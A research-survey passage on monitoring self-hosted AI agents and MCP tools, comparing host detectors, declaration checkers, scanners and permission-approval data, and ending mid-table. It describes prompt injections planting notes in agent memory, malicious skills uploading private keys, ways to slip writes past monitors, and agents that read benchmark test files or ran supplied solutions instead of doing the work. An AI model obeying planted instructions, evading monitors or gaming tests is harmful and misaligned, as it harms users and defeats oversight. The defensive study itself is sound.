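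A self-hosted agent, such as Claude Code or the open-source assistant OpenClaw, runs on its user's machine and stores notes and settings there between sessions. In the agent that Chen and colleagues tested, `MEMORY.md` holds facts worth keeping, `SOUL.md` and several other files hold instructions, and `openclaw.json` holds the configuration. These files shape how the agent acts, so one line planted by a prompt injection can affect sessions long afterward. For example, a web page might get an agent to note that its user wants every invoice copied to a certain address.

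The agent is supposed to take notes, and it can write a false note with the same account, program and system calls as a true one. A host can't block these writes the way it can block connections to a forbidden server, because the agent needs to write notes.

Chen and colleagues state their overlap condition, π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*), for one of the agent's files, *R*. Let *L*(*R*) be the legitimate operations on the file, *M*(*R*) those that an attacker causes, and π_O what a monitor with observation model *O* receives about an operation. Attacks and legitimate updates overlap if

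∃*a* ∈ *M*(*R*), ∃*ℓ* ∈ *L*(*R*) : π_O(*a*) = π_O(*ℓ*)

The attacker can cause at least one operation that gives the monitor exactly the same input as a legitimate operation on the same file.

Here that input covers only the current operation's account, file and type, and details such as the change in file size. Software that also read the new text or was given the agent's task might tell the two apart.

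### Runs with and without changes

The agent worked on four kinds of task: coding, answering research questions, configuring itself and doing operations work, and everyday file handling. The detectors were trained on 176 harmless runs of 81 scenarios. Another 60 harmless runs, three for each of 20 new scenarios, were used to measure false positives. The agent changed its own files in 32 of these 60 runs but not in the other 28. This split is useful because a detector that only detects file changes can appear to be good at catching attacks.

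In 35 of the 55 attack runs, text planted in a user message, a file or a tool's reply made the model write something harmful that stayed in its files. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to perform operations such as deleting a file or making it unreadable. That is reasonable in a study that assumes the attacker has already subverted the agent, but these runs don't show that a prompt injection would make a model do the same.

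Besides STIDE, the tests included three well-known host tools. AIDE compares files before and after a run, Falco applies written rules to system calls, and UNICORN learns what graphs of processes and files normally look like. The researchers wrote the AIDE policy and the Falco rule specifically for the agent's own files. The last five detectors in the table use little more than the size and timing of writes.

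| Detector | Attack runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Of those where the agent changed its files | Of those where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 26 of 28 |
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 | 8 of 20 |
| Statistics, all workloads together | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
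| Statistics, one model per workload | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Sum of small trees | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |

UNICORN's totals are smaller because it couldn't process every run. AIDE flagged every harmless run in which the agent changed only its own files, so its alarms show only that a file changed. Falco's alarms are similar, although its rule missed some changes.

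### Why STIDE flagged nearly everything

STIDE flagged all 55 attack runs, but it also flagged 97% of harmless runs. At that rate, it would have flagged about 53 of the attack runs even if the attacks had left no trace, so its perfect detection rate is almost no evidence that it can recognize attacks. If 1% of runs contained an attack, 1.03% of the runs it flagged would contain one.

In this test, a single unfamiliar sequence of six system calls in one of the agent's main programs was enough to trigger an alarm, and a run contains many sequences. If one in 1,000 sequences is unfamiliar and these occur independently, 97% of runs with 3,500 sequences contain at least one.

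Agents also do new things for harmless reasons. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded an agent's system calls in three runs of the same task, checking a bibliography for fabricated entries. The agent started `curl`, a program for fetching web pages, 32 times in the third run and never in the first two. All three runs passed the task's tests.

They also measured how similar repeated runs are, looking separately at commands, files and hosts. If *p*ₐ(*r*) is the share of resource *r* in run *a*, the similarity of two runs is

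Σ min(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*)) / Σ max(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*))

averaged over the three types of resource. It is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60. Sets that mixed in runs of a very different task averaged 0.30, so there is a pattern to learn, but a loose one.

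STIDE would probably raise fewer than 58 false alarms with more training data and a less sensitive threshold. It had only 35 to 51 training runs per workload here. Warrender and colleagues' version raised an alarm only after several mismatches close together, and Hofmeyr and colleagues ignored sequences that differed only slightly from known ones. These changes wouldn't help much with detecting the attacks, though, because a harmful note doesn't require unusual system calls.

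### Narrower detectors

The statistical models are more selective. For each write, they compare the change in file size, δ, and the logarithm of the time since the last such write, *q*, with the averages for that file and type of operation:

score = max( |δ − μ_δ| / σ_δ , |*q* − μ_q| / σ_q )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in harmless runs, and a score of 2 or more raises an alarm. In an invented example, ordinary notes add 400 bytes on average with a standard deviation of 100. If the timing is normal, a planted note of 700 bytes scores 3 and raises an alarm, while one of 450 bytes scores 0.5 and passes. An attacker who knows this can keep the note short. The experiments didn't include attackers who timed their writes to blend in.

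The decision tree and the sum of small trees tied for the fewest false alarms, but the decision tree was trained on examples of attacks as well as harmless runs. These five detectors cover only the 23 attacks that involved a write of measurable size. Chen and colleagues report the other 32 as outside the methods' scope, which is fair when comparing methods. But an operator who relies on the decision tree alone would miss those 32 attacks, so its detection rate is 15 of 55, or 27%.

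### Blocking, tracing and restoring

If a detector can't recognise harmful writes, an operator might lock the files instead. The researchers tried six ways of altering `MEMORY.md`, including overwriting it, deleting it and replacing it with another file. Making the file read-only stopped direct writes, but the agent could still delete or replace it because it controlled the directory. Linux's immutable flag and two access-control systems, AppArmor and Landlock, stopped all six. However, these controls also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same agent account.

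Tracing an attack back to its source worked well and would help an investigator afterward, but it didn't separate attacks from ordinary work. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attack runs with 21 harmless runs of the same tasks. In all 42, the system-call records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had written to it. Where the suspect text had come from a file, the records also linked the agent's read of that file to the later write in 12 of 13 attack runs and all 13 harmless runs.

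Backups were the most dependable defence. Copies in storage that the agent couldn't write to survived even attacks that tried to destroy them, and restored the files in all eight attacks tested. But someone has to notice the attack and choose a copy made before it, and restoring that copy discards any legitimate notes written since.

These experiments used one agent, a lightweight reimplementation of the core of OpenClaw, so the percentages may not hold for other agents. The 60 harmless runs came from 20 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent runs would. Adjusted for this, the 95% interval for AIDE's false positive rate runs from 33% to 73%. The rate also depends heavily on the agent's job. Only about 15% of coding runs changed the agent's own files, whereas operations runs changed two on average, so AIDE would raise far fewer alerts on a coding agent. Every attack was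 a change to a file, so the study has no results for harmful emails or payments.

### Effects that no declaration mentions

Host monitoring is more likely to detect an attack that crosses a boundary harmless work doesn't cross. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an attacker adds a script to a citation-checking skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain type of task. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then checks the citations as expected. The agent's log contains one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to the server.

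AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. Its rules forbid reading private keys and other secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list. The researchers tested the rules on five attacks hidden in skills, running each five times, and on the same tasks without the malicious instruction.

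The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attacked runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. AgentSpy raised no alarm in the 32 runs where no attack took place, which is a good result, but 32 runs of five tasks are too few to rule out a false positive rate of several percent. In all four misses, the script added an attacker's server to the settings of Git, a tool for managing versions of code. The change stayed inside the workspace and would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that server. A note planted in `MEMORY.md` is similar, because the write is permitted and the damage comes later.

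AgentSpy applies its rules with Falco, the tool that flagged 21 of 60 harmless runs in the self-state tests. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, got a much worse result with Falco's default rules, which they translated for their collection of 4,047 agent sessions. The rules flagged every session, attacked or not. These rules treat starting a shell, reading the list of accounts and creating hidden files as suspicious because servers rarely do these things, but the tested agent did them routinely. False alarms therefore depend much more on the rules than on the software that applies them.

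King and colleagues also show that a declaration may reveal little about an attack. They made 82 malicious modifications to real MCP servers, and 52 left the published list of tools unchanged. A scanner that reads only these declarations did about as well as chance, flagging 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of those in which none did.

One remedy is to compare a tool's effects with its advertised purpose before anyone relies on it. *SkillSentry* (2026) does this by running an agent with a skill and checking the skill's behaviour against what its stated function should require. It averaged an F1 score of 96% in standard tests and 86% when attackers had added harmful behaviour to harmless skills.

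*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared checks on a running agent's tool calls with checks in the kernel. The study took 38 rules from the instruction files of software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, an agent generated three violations: one by a direct tool call, one through a script and one hidden in a file that looked harmless. The study's kernel monitor detected 77% of the violations, while three monitors of tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The monitors did about equally well on direct violations, so nearly all of the gap comes from the indirect ones. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the results don't show how often real agents break rules indirectly.

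### The task and its purpose

A record of system calls doesn't show why an agent acted. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentSight* that a generic system monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a subverted agent writing a malicious one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in finding unauthorised agents on company machines. An agent and an ordinary program can run the same script with the same shell and connection pattern, so a rule based only on behaviour flags both or neither.

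King and colleagues measured what each level contributes. They trained or prompted ten detectors using the agent's transcript and tool declarations, its system calls, or both. The scores below are average AUROCs (guessing scores 0.5):

| Attack | Transcript and declarations | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading passwords or keys directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
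| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The secret copying never appears in the transcript. The instructions in retrieved documents mainly change what the agent writes, and writing text produces few distinctive system calls. Using both the transcript and the system-call record is the safest choice across these attacks, but some attacks, such as a tool that returns false information, leave no sign in either.

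These scores come from tests in which the detectors had examples of the same kinds of attack. On unfamiliar kinds, the best detector scored 0.92 using system calls alone. Its score fell to 0.76 when the researchers hid network addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained it. A real monitor can also use these addresses and names, but an attacker can easily change them.

Missing context also makes it hard to write rules for the operating system. Zheng, Wu and colleagues examined 1,127 rules from 64 software projects. Every rule concerned something a computer could observe, but only 26% were specific enough to apply as written. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9% required knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update.

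ActPlane therefore lets the agent turn general instructions into specific rules, for example:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

This stops an attempt to commit a change with Git unless the tests have passed. A subverted agent could write useless rules, but it can't weaken those the operator loaded before the run. The translation was also imperfect, and the monitor wrongly blocked 18 of 76 traces that complied with the rules, although many of these traces were deliberately made to come close to a violation. Agents went on to comply after 98% of detected violations when the monitor gave a reason, but after only 31% when they received a bare error.

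AgentSight instead connects an agent's actions with their purpose. It reads the agent's exchanges with its model on the user's machine, where they are not encrypted, and matches them to system calls by process, timing and shared details such as file names. A second language model then judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test, an agent building a program read a web page that contained instructions to send the machine's list of accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the run to 37 events, and the second model flagged the upload as not fitting the task. This is a single demonstration without a false positive rate, and Bühler and colleagues warn that planted text can mislead models used as judges.

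Detecting misbehaviour by an agent when there is no attacker takes the same kind of judgement. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. In six of them, the agent had read the benchmark's test files, and in two it had run the supplied solution instead of doing the work. The system calls showed these actions, but opening a test file is the same operation as opening any other file, so two researchers who knew the agent's task had to read the records to recognise the cheating.

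## Surveys of published tool declarations

Most of the monitors described so far assume that a tool's declaration is correct. If it is wrong, a call that departs from it may be evidence only of an error in the documentation, not of a problem with the agent. During 2026 several researchers collected published MCP declarations in bulk to find out how complete and accurate they are.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

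The weather tool that also stores the user's city comes from Shi and colleagues (a different team from the one that built Progent). Their definition of an inconsistent declaration covers both a tool's job and its side effects, and it treats the tool's name and input schema as part of the declaration. They distinguish seven types, which they illustrate with variants of a tool that searches files:

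| Type | Declaration | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
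| Changed state | Search local files by name | Lets every user of the machine change the folder |
| Data leak | Search local files by name | Uploads the query to another server |

The first four rows concern the tool's job and the last three its side effects.

The rule about side effects requires a declaration to cover every side effect the tool has (Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ_claim), but the declaration may also cover many that the tool doesn't have. A declaration that says the tool may change any file and contact any machine passes this part of the test whatever the code does. A shell tool's declaration, for instance, can be accurate and still rule nothing out. The study therefore measures whether declarations are true, which is a weaker requirement than being narrow enough for a monitor to use.

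### How a language model checks a declaration

Thousands of tool declarations were too many to check against their code by hand, so Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. It scans a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own functions called from it (down to three levels), and any sensitive operations, such as network requests or file changes.

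A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the declaration and this bundle of code twice, once with a prompt to judge whether the two are consistent and once with a prompt to look for inconsistencies. If its answers differ, even just about the type of inconsistency, it receives a third prompt to weigh both arguments and decide.

The wording of the question greatly affected the results. On 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The suspicious prompt found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

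That 97% is too high for the whole collection. The checker had flagged 200 of the 400 tools and passed the other 200, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. At that rate, the checker missed about 380 inconsistent tools overall and correctly flagged about 1,830, a detection rate of roughly 83%. Because this estimate relies on only five misses, its 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 94%.

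The checker reads code and never runs it. If a tool sends a request to an outside service, the code shows the request but not what the service does with it.

### How many declarations are wrong

Shi and colleagues ran the checker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 had no description, perhaps because MCP's Python kit can take the description from a code comment, and some developers don't write one. Excluding those tools, the checker flagged 11.2%.

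Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. An agent connected to three of these servers at random would therefore have about a 73% chance of having at least one such tool. However, operators don't pick servers at random, and the cases are concentrated, with 60% of them on the 183 servers that have three or more inconsistent tools.

Overclaimed functions are the largest type, at 35% of the cases. Undisclosed side effects account for 25%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of the collection. One tool is described as asking for the user's approval before it submits an order to an exchange, but its code submits the order straight away. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service.

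Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, surveyed 10,831 servers in several programming languages, a larger sample than the Python study's, and checked for a wider range of defects. They counted 931 cases of undeclared behaviour, 773 of missing side effects and 572 of overclaiming, where the description includes behaviour that the code lacks. Undeclared behaviour was therefore more common than overclaiming, which was the largest type in the Python study. The most common factual error was a wrong explanation of a parameter, with 3,449 cases. An agent that relies on such an explanation can make a call that fits the schema but does something the agent did not intend.

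These counts are rougher than DCIChecker's because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels, and because the paper calls the counted items servers in some places and tools or cases in others. Both surveys suggest that wrong declarations are common, but neither shows which kind of error is most common.

### Careless and hostile providers

Shi and colleagues chose not to attribute motives, so their study gives no count of hostile tools. Code is often poor evidence of intent. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its function looks up exchange rates, probably because of a copying mistake. Another is described as only echoing a message, but its reply also contains a secret key from the server's settings. The developer may have leaked the key deliberately, or may have added that code while debugging and forgotten to remove it.

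Most cases seem to be careless. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, 66% of these tools share their server's most common type of error, as one would expect if a developer had repeated a habit or reused a template. Many overclaims also seem to describe features that the developer intended to add.

Providers also have a commercial motive, since a description partly serves to advertise a tool to the model. When Wang and colleagues had servers with the same function compete, a server with a well-written description received 72% of the selections, compared with a baseline of 20%. They tested good descriptions rather than false ones, but the result shows how much a provider can gain from the wording.

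Some providers are hostile, and one published email server secretly copied its users' messages to an outsider. But hostile providers may be a small minority of those whose tools are inconsistent with their declarations. If 20 of the 19,200 tools were malicious and the checker flagged all of them, only about 1% of its 1,907 alarms would point to an attack. Checking code against declarations is therefore useful for finding tools that need correcting, but an alarm is weak evidence that the provider is an attacker. The checker's accuracy on malicious code is also unknown, because the tests didn't include code written to mislead it.

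### Valid schemas and missing annotations

Surveys of popular servers can give too favourable a picture, because somebody has already chosen servers that work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that run on the user's own machine and come through npm, the main distribution system for JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available.

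The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, and none of the tools had a fatal error in its input schema. The true share of such servers with a fatal schema error is therefore probably below 1.5%, so a monitor should be able to read the schemas.

But a schema describes only the shape of the input. All seven file tools in the table above, including the one that deletes the file, could have the same valid schema, with a single text field called `name`. A valid schema can also be very loose. The current Model Context Protocol specification allows a tool that takes no input to declare `{ "type": "object" }`, which accepts any fields, although it recommends a stricter form. The schema in its weather tool example also allows undeclared fields. A tool may also publish a schema for its output, which lets a client check the form of the reply but not whether the tool did anything else.

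Annotations come closer to describing behaviour, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had none. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of them and 122 had none, so developers seem to make this choice for a whole server. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. The random sample is better evidence, although local npm servers make up only 31% of the registry, and hosted servers may differ.

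These figures show whether tools have annotations, not whether the annotations are true. The July 2026 specification still requires clients to treat annotations as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) applied its warning to all descriptions of a tool's behaviour, with annotations as an example.

When developers first proposed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust, according to a post by Model Context Protocol. The defaults already assume the worst, so honestly marking a tool as destructive changes nothing. An annotation makes a difference only when it leads the client to drop a safeguard, such as skipping confirmation for a tool marked read-only, and a hostile provider would write that same annotation.

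A missing annotation is therefore a fairly safe defect if the client follows the defaults, though the post notes that not all clients do so strictly. It does cause extra alarms. A client that asks for confirmation before using any tool without annotations would interrupt the user for more than half the tools in the random draw, many of which probably only read data.

### Declarations that change after someone has checked them

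A declaration that was accurate when audited may have changed since. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 observations of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. The study examined the registry's descriptions of whole servers, which are at most 100 characters long, not the descriptions of individual tools that a model receives.

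Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers changed this blurb, and within 89 days 6.9% did. The shares that changed any part of their registry entry, such as the version number, were 11.9% and about 19%. The 89-day figures are less certain because they depend on the smaller number of servers in the registry at the start.

The most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, and three quarters of servers never changed. As a result, although about 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, only about 12% changed within 30 days. New servers changed most. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate of description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth.

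Bharti found that re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the already known servers that later changed their description, and none of the new arrivals. He recommends storing a fingerprint of the text with each audit result, re-checking a server whenever its fingerprint no longer matches, and going through the whole registry at regular intervals. At the registry's size in July, fingerprints would have triggered about 39 re-checks a day.

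Bharti also runs a scanner of such descriptions, and its results show how easily an audit goes out of date. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) concerned text that the registry no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it used an old copy of the registry.

Fingerprints here, as in Gupta's gate for tool contracts, cannot reveal a change to a tool if the provider leaves the declaration text the same. Bharti did not observe the live tools, so the 3.3% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often tools change behavior.

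### What each defect does to a monitor

Suppose the customer-service agent's `send_email` tool also sends a copy of every email to an analytics company, and the declaration omits this. A monitor that checks calls against the declaration would accept each email and miss the copy. A host monitor that compares the tool's effects with its declaration would raise an alarm at every email. Those alarms would correctly identify undeclared behavior in the tool, but they would not be evidence that anybody had subverted the agent. The operator would have to investigate, then either remove the tool or permit the copies, after which the host monitor would accept them.

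An overclaim has the opposite effect. Suppose `send_email` is described as able to attach files, but the code has no such feature. An operator, or a language model that writes policies, may then permit the tool to read the folder with customer records. Legitimate emails never use this permission, so nobody notices that it is unnecessary, and an attacker who takes over the tool can read the records without raising an alarm. In the notation used for side effects, the monitor accepts everything in Ψ_claim, so an attacker can use the effects in Ψ_claim \ Ψ_act without being detected.

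Declaring a safeguard that the tool lacks is worse, because an operator who believes that the exchange tool requests approval before it submits an order has little reason to add a second confirmation. Each order then goes through without approval, and the calls appear to match the declaration. Calls also appear to match an ambiguous description such as "process local files", because hardly any file operation would contradict it.

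Outdated declarations are the most likely to cause false alarms. Suppose a tool's developer renames the `to` field to `recipient` and forgets to update the schema. A monitor that enforces the schema will reject every correct call and accept only calls that the tool can't handle. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 407 bug reports about MCP servers and found 14 faults in which the declared parameters and the actual inputs disagreed, and another seven that involved mismatched or outdated tool interfaces. These make up about 5% of the faults it classified. Bug reports are a biased sample, because users complain when a call fails, and an undisclosed upload breaks nothing. They therefore can't show how common omissions are.

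An outdated tool description doesn't always cause false alarms. When the developer changes the tool but not its description, adding the analytics copy creates an omission and removing a feature creates an overclaim.

The operator also has to decide which version of a declaration the monitor should use. MCP lets a server change its list of tools at any time, and only recommends that servers notify clients subscribed to such changes. If the monitor keeps the copy the operator approved, it may block correct calls after a legitimate update, much as Praetor did when Dang replaced some of its agent's tools. If it always fetches the latest version, it avoids those false alarms, but the provider can then permit anything by rewriting the declaration. Keeping the approved copy is safer when an outsider runs the server, though someone has to review each update promptly.

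### Who writes the specification

On Unix, the person who wrote the specification was usually trying to protect the machine. Researchers such as Ko had no reason to make a program look safer or more capable than it was. Some used material from the programs' developers, as Sekar and Uppuluri did when they based their FTP rules on a manual page, but they were looking for ways to restrict the program and so could catch mistakes in that material.

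With MCP, the provider's text can reach the monitor directly. Providers know their tools better than most operators do, and operators don't have to write the declarations themselves, whereas labour was the main expense of written specifications on Unix. But the provider also wants models to choose the tool, and may be the party the monitor should guard against. Package managers mediate trust for ordinary software, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) points out that MCP has no equivalent layer. Only 37.2% of the 1,723 applications in the study make a tool wait for a person's approval.

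The problem is much smaller when one company runs both the agent and the tools. A Model Context Protocol post suggests that a company can base its policies on annotations from its own servers, while those from an unknown server are informational at best. It adds that, in practice, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it.

An operator can restore the Unix arrangement by treating the provider's declaration as a draft, as in Gupta's contracts. The schema is a reasonable starting point for the form of a call, but the operator still has to decide who may receive an email, because no provider could know that.

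Having the defender write the specification does not guarantee a good one. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied checks that agent developers had written for their own programs. They examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply, for instance by running the tool that the model names. The program has to check the reply, which may be wrong or manipulated.

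A program's code doesn't show which checks are missing, so Weng and colleagues had one language model describe what each call was for, without mentioning the existing checks. A second model, which never received the code, derived the constraints that the call needed. A third listed the checks in the code, and a fourth compared those checks with the constraints. Human reviewers examined all or a sample of each step's output.

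The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed. In most of these cases, the program checked the property only for some values or on some paths through the code. At 82% of the call sites, the code had checks both before and after the call, yet only 5.3% met every constraint. Checks on the model's reply had the most gaps, with 72% of the needed constraints unmet. Programs often tested whether a reply had a readable format but not whether the model was allowed to choose the proposed action, and a valid schema has the same weakness.

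The 63% depends on a judgement about what each call needs, and other analysts would list somewhat different requirements. Weng and colleagues ruled out 83% of the gaps as security threats, so the figure does not measure danger. Some of the remaining gaps directly concern monitoring. In one coding agent, an optional safety check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with the policy. If the model's answer is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call.

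## Reports from real use: alarms, approvals and incidents

An alarm is useful only if whoever receives it responds correctly, and tests of monitors rarely measure the response. Most of the evidence comes from security analysts, who have handled such alarms for decades, and from companies that sell agents and record how users respond to permission requests. Published incidents add a few cases in which the cause is known.

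### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Many organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that investigates possible attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often report events that didn't happen, two disagreed, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

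The 99% in the title comes from one analyst's remark, not a measurement. Other estimates varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the tool is wrong. More often, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, the alarm is what one analyst called a benign trigger, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the machine's owner knows about and keeps for a business reason. A deviation from an agent's specification can also be a benign trigger, as when the agent skips a required summary for a customer who only asked for the opening hours.

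A more accurate detector won't remove benign triggers, because those detections are already correct. Somebody has to change the rule to fit the site. The analysts therefore thought most highly of rules they had written for a particular organisation.

Some rules are so crude that they flag harmless activity. One centre had a customer that sold a folding table known as a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, and the centre couldn't safely switch the rule off. AEGIS made the same kind of mistake with harmless database queries that contained the word OR.

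Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a monitor's correct alarms and to stop letting it block anything. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. This is common, because a wrong automatic response can interrupt business.

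The study was small, and most of its participants worked in Britain for centres that had agreed to take part. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a major problem. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a later survey of hundreds of professionals by the security company Vectra, which again found widespread complaints about false positives, though Vectra sells detection tools.

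Careful review isn't perfect either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. An operator who reviews an agent's alarms may have less experience than these analysts.

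### Scanners that flag nearly every server

Security scanners for MCP servers also raise too many alarms. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested STIDE on agents, collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

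A warning that applies to nearly every server can't help anyone choose between them. The sample differs slightly from what users encounter because, as Afsar points out, the researchers repaired broken servers until they ran, but the repairs don't explain why so many alerts were wrong.

Using a language model as the scanner doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched the code of 19,000 servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, which used a different model, examined a random sample of 2,287 of those and kept 438, or 19%. The two models disagreed about most of the sampled reports, so at least one of them must often have been wrong.

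Reports from one newer scanner, described in *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), were correct much more often. The scanner combines a language model with fixed checks on the source code. Analysts tried to reproduce the claimed effect of 150 reports from 100 servers in an isolated environment, and succeeded for 124 (83%). The scanner also looks for tools that are dangerous only in combination, and 19 of the 20 such reports in the sample were correct.

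An attacker could exploit these flaws, but they are not evidence that anyone has. Zha and colleagues assume that the server is honest, and scanners can do badly on dishonest ones. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test in which mcp-scan, a widely known scanner, detected four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. All four had harmful text in their tool descriptions. A scanner can therefore raise many alarms about ordinary servers and still miss nearly all the malicious ones.

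### Permission requests that users approve by habit

An agent's request for permission is also a kind of alarm. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file, whether or not the action looked suspicious. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

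A high approval rate would be fine if users refused the dangerous requests. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

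Approval is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe. If users approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

so the odds fall by only 11%. After 50 requests they fall by about 2%. This is a rough calculation, because the 97% comes from real users and the other figures from testers. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than real users.

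Permission requests also carry little information, because nearly all are for harmless actions. When agents ask permission for everything, an operator can't infer from a request that something is wrong, or from an approval that anyone checked.

Users also change the rules to get fewer approval requests, so unnecessary alarms can loosen the policy itself. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

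Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which may mean that they pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking a design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions.

### Error rates of automatic approval

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most permission requests with a language model that approves or blocks calls. In August 2026 the company began making it the default on several plans. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The model judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions.

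The model works in two stages. A quick first stage is deliberately strict, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flags. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| Test data | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
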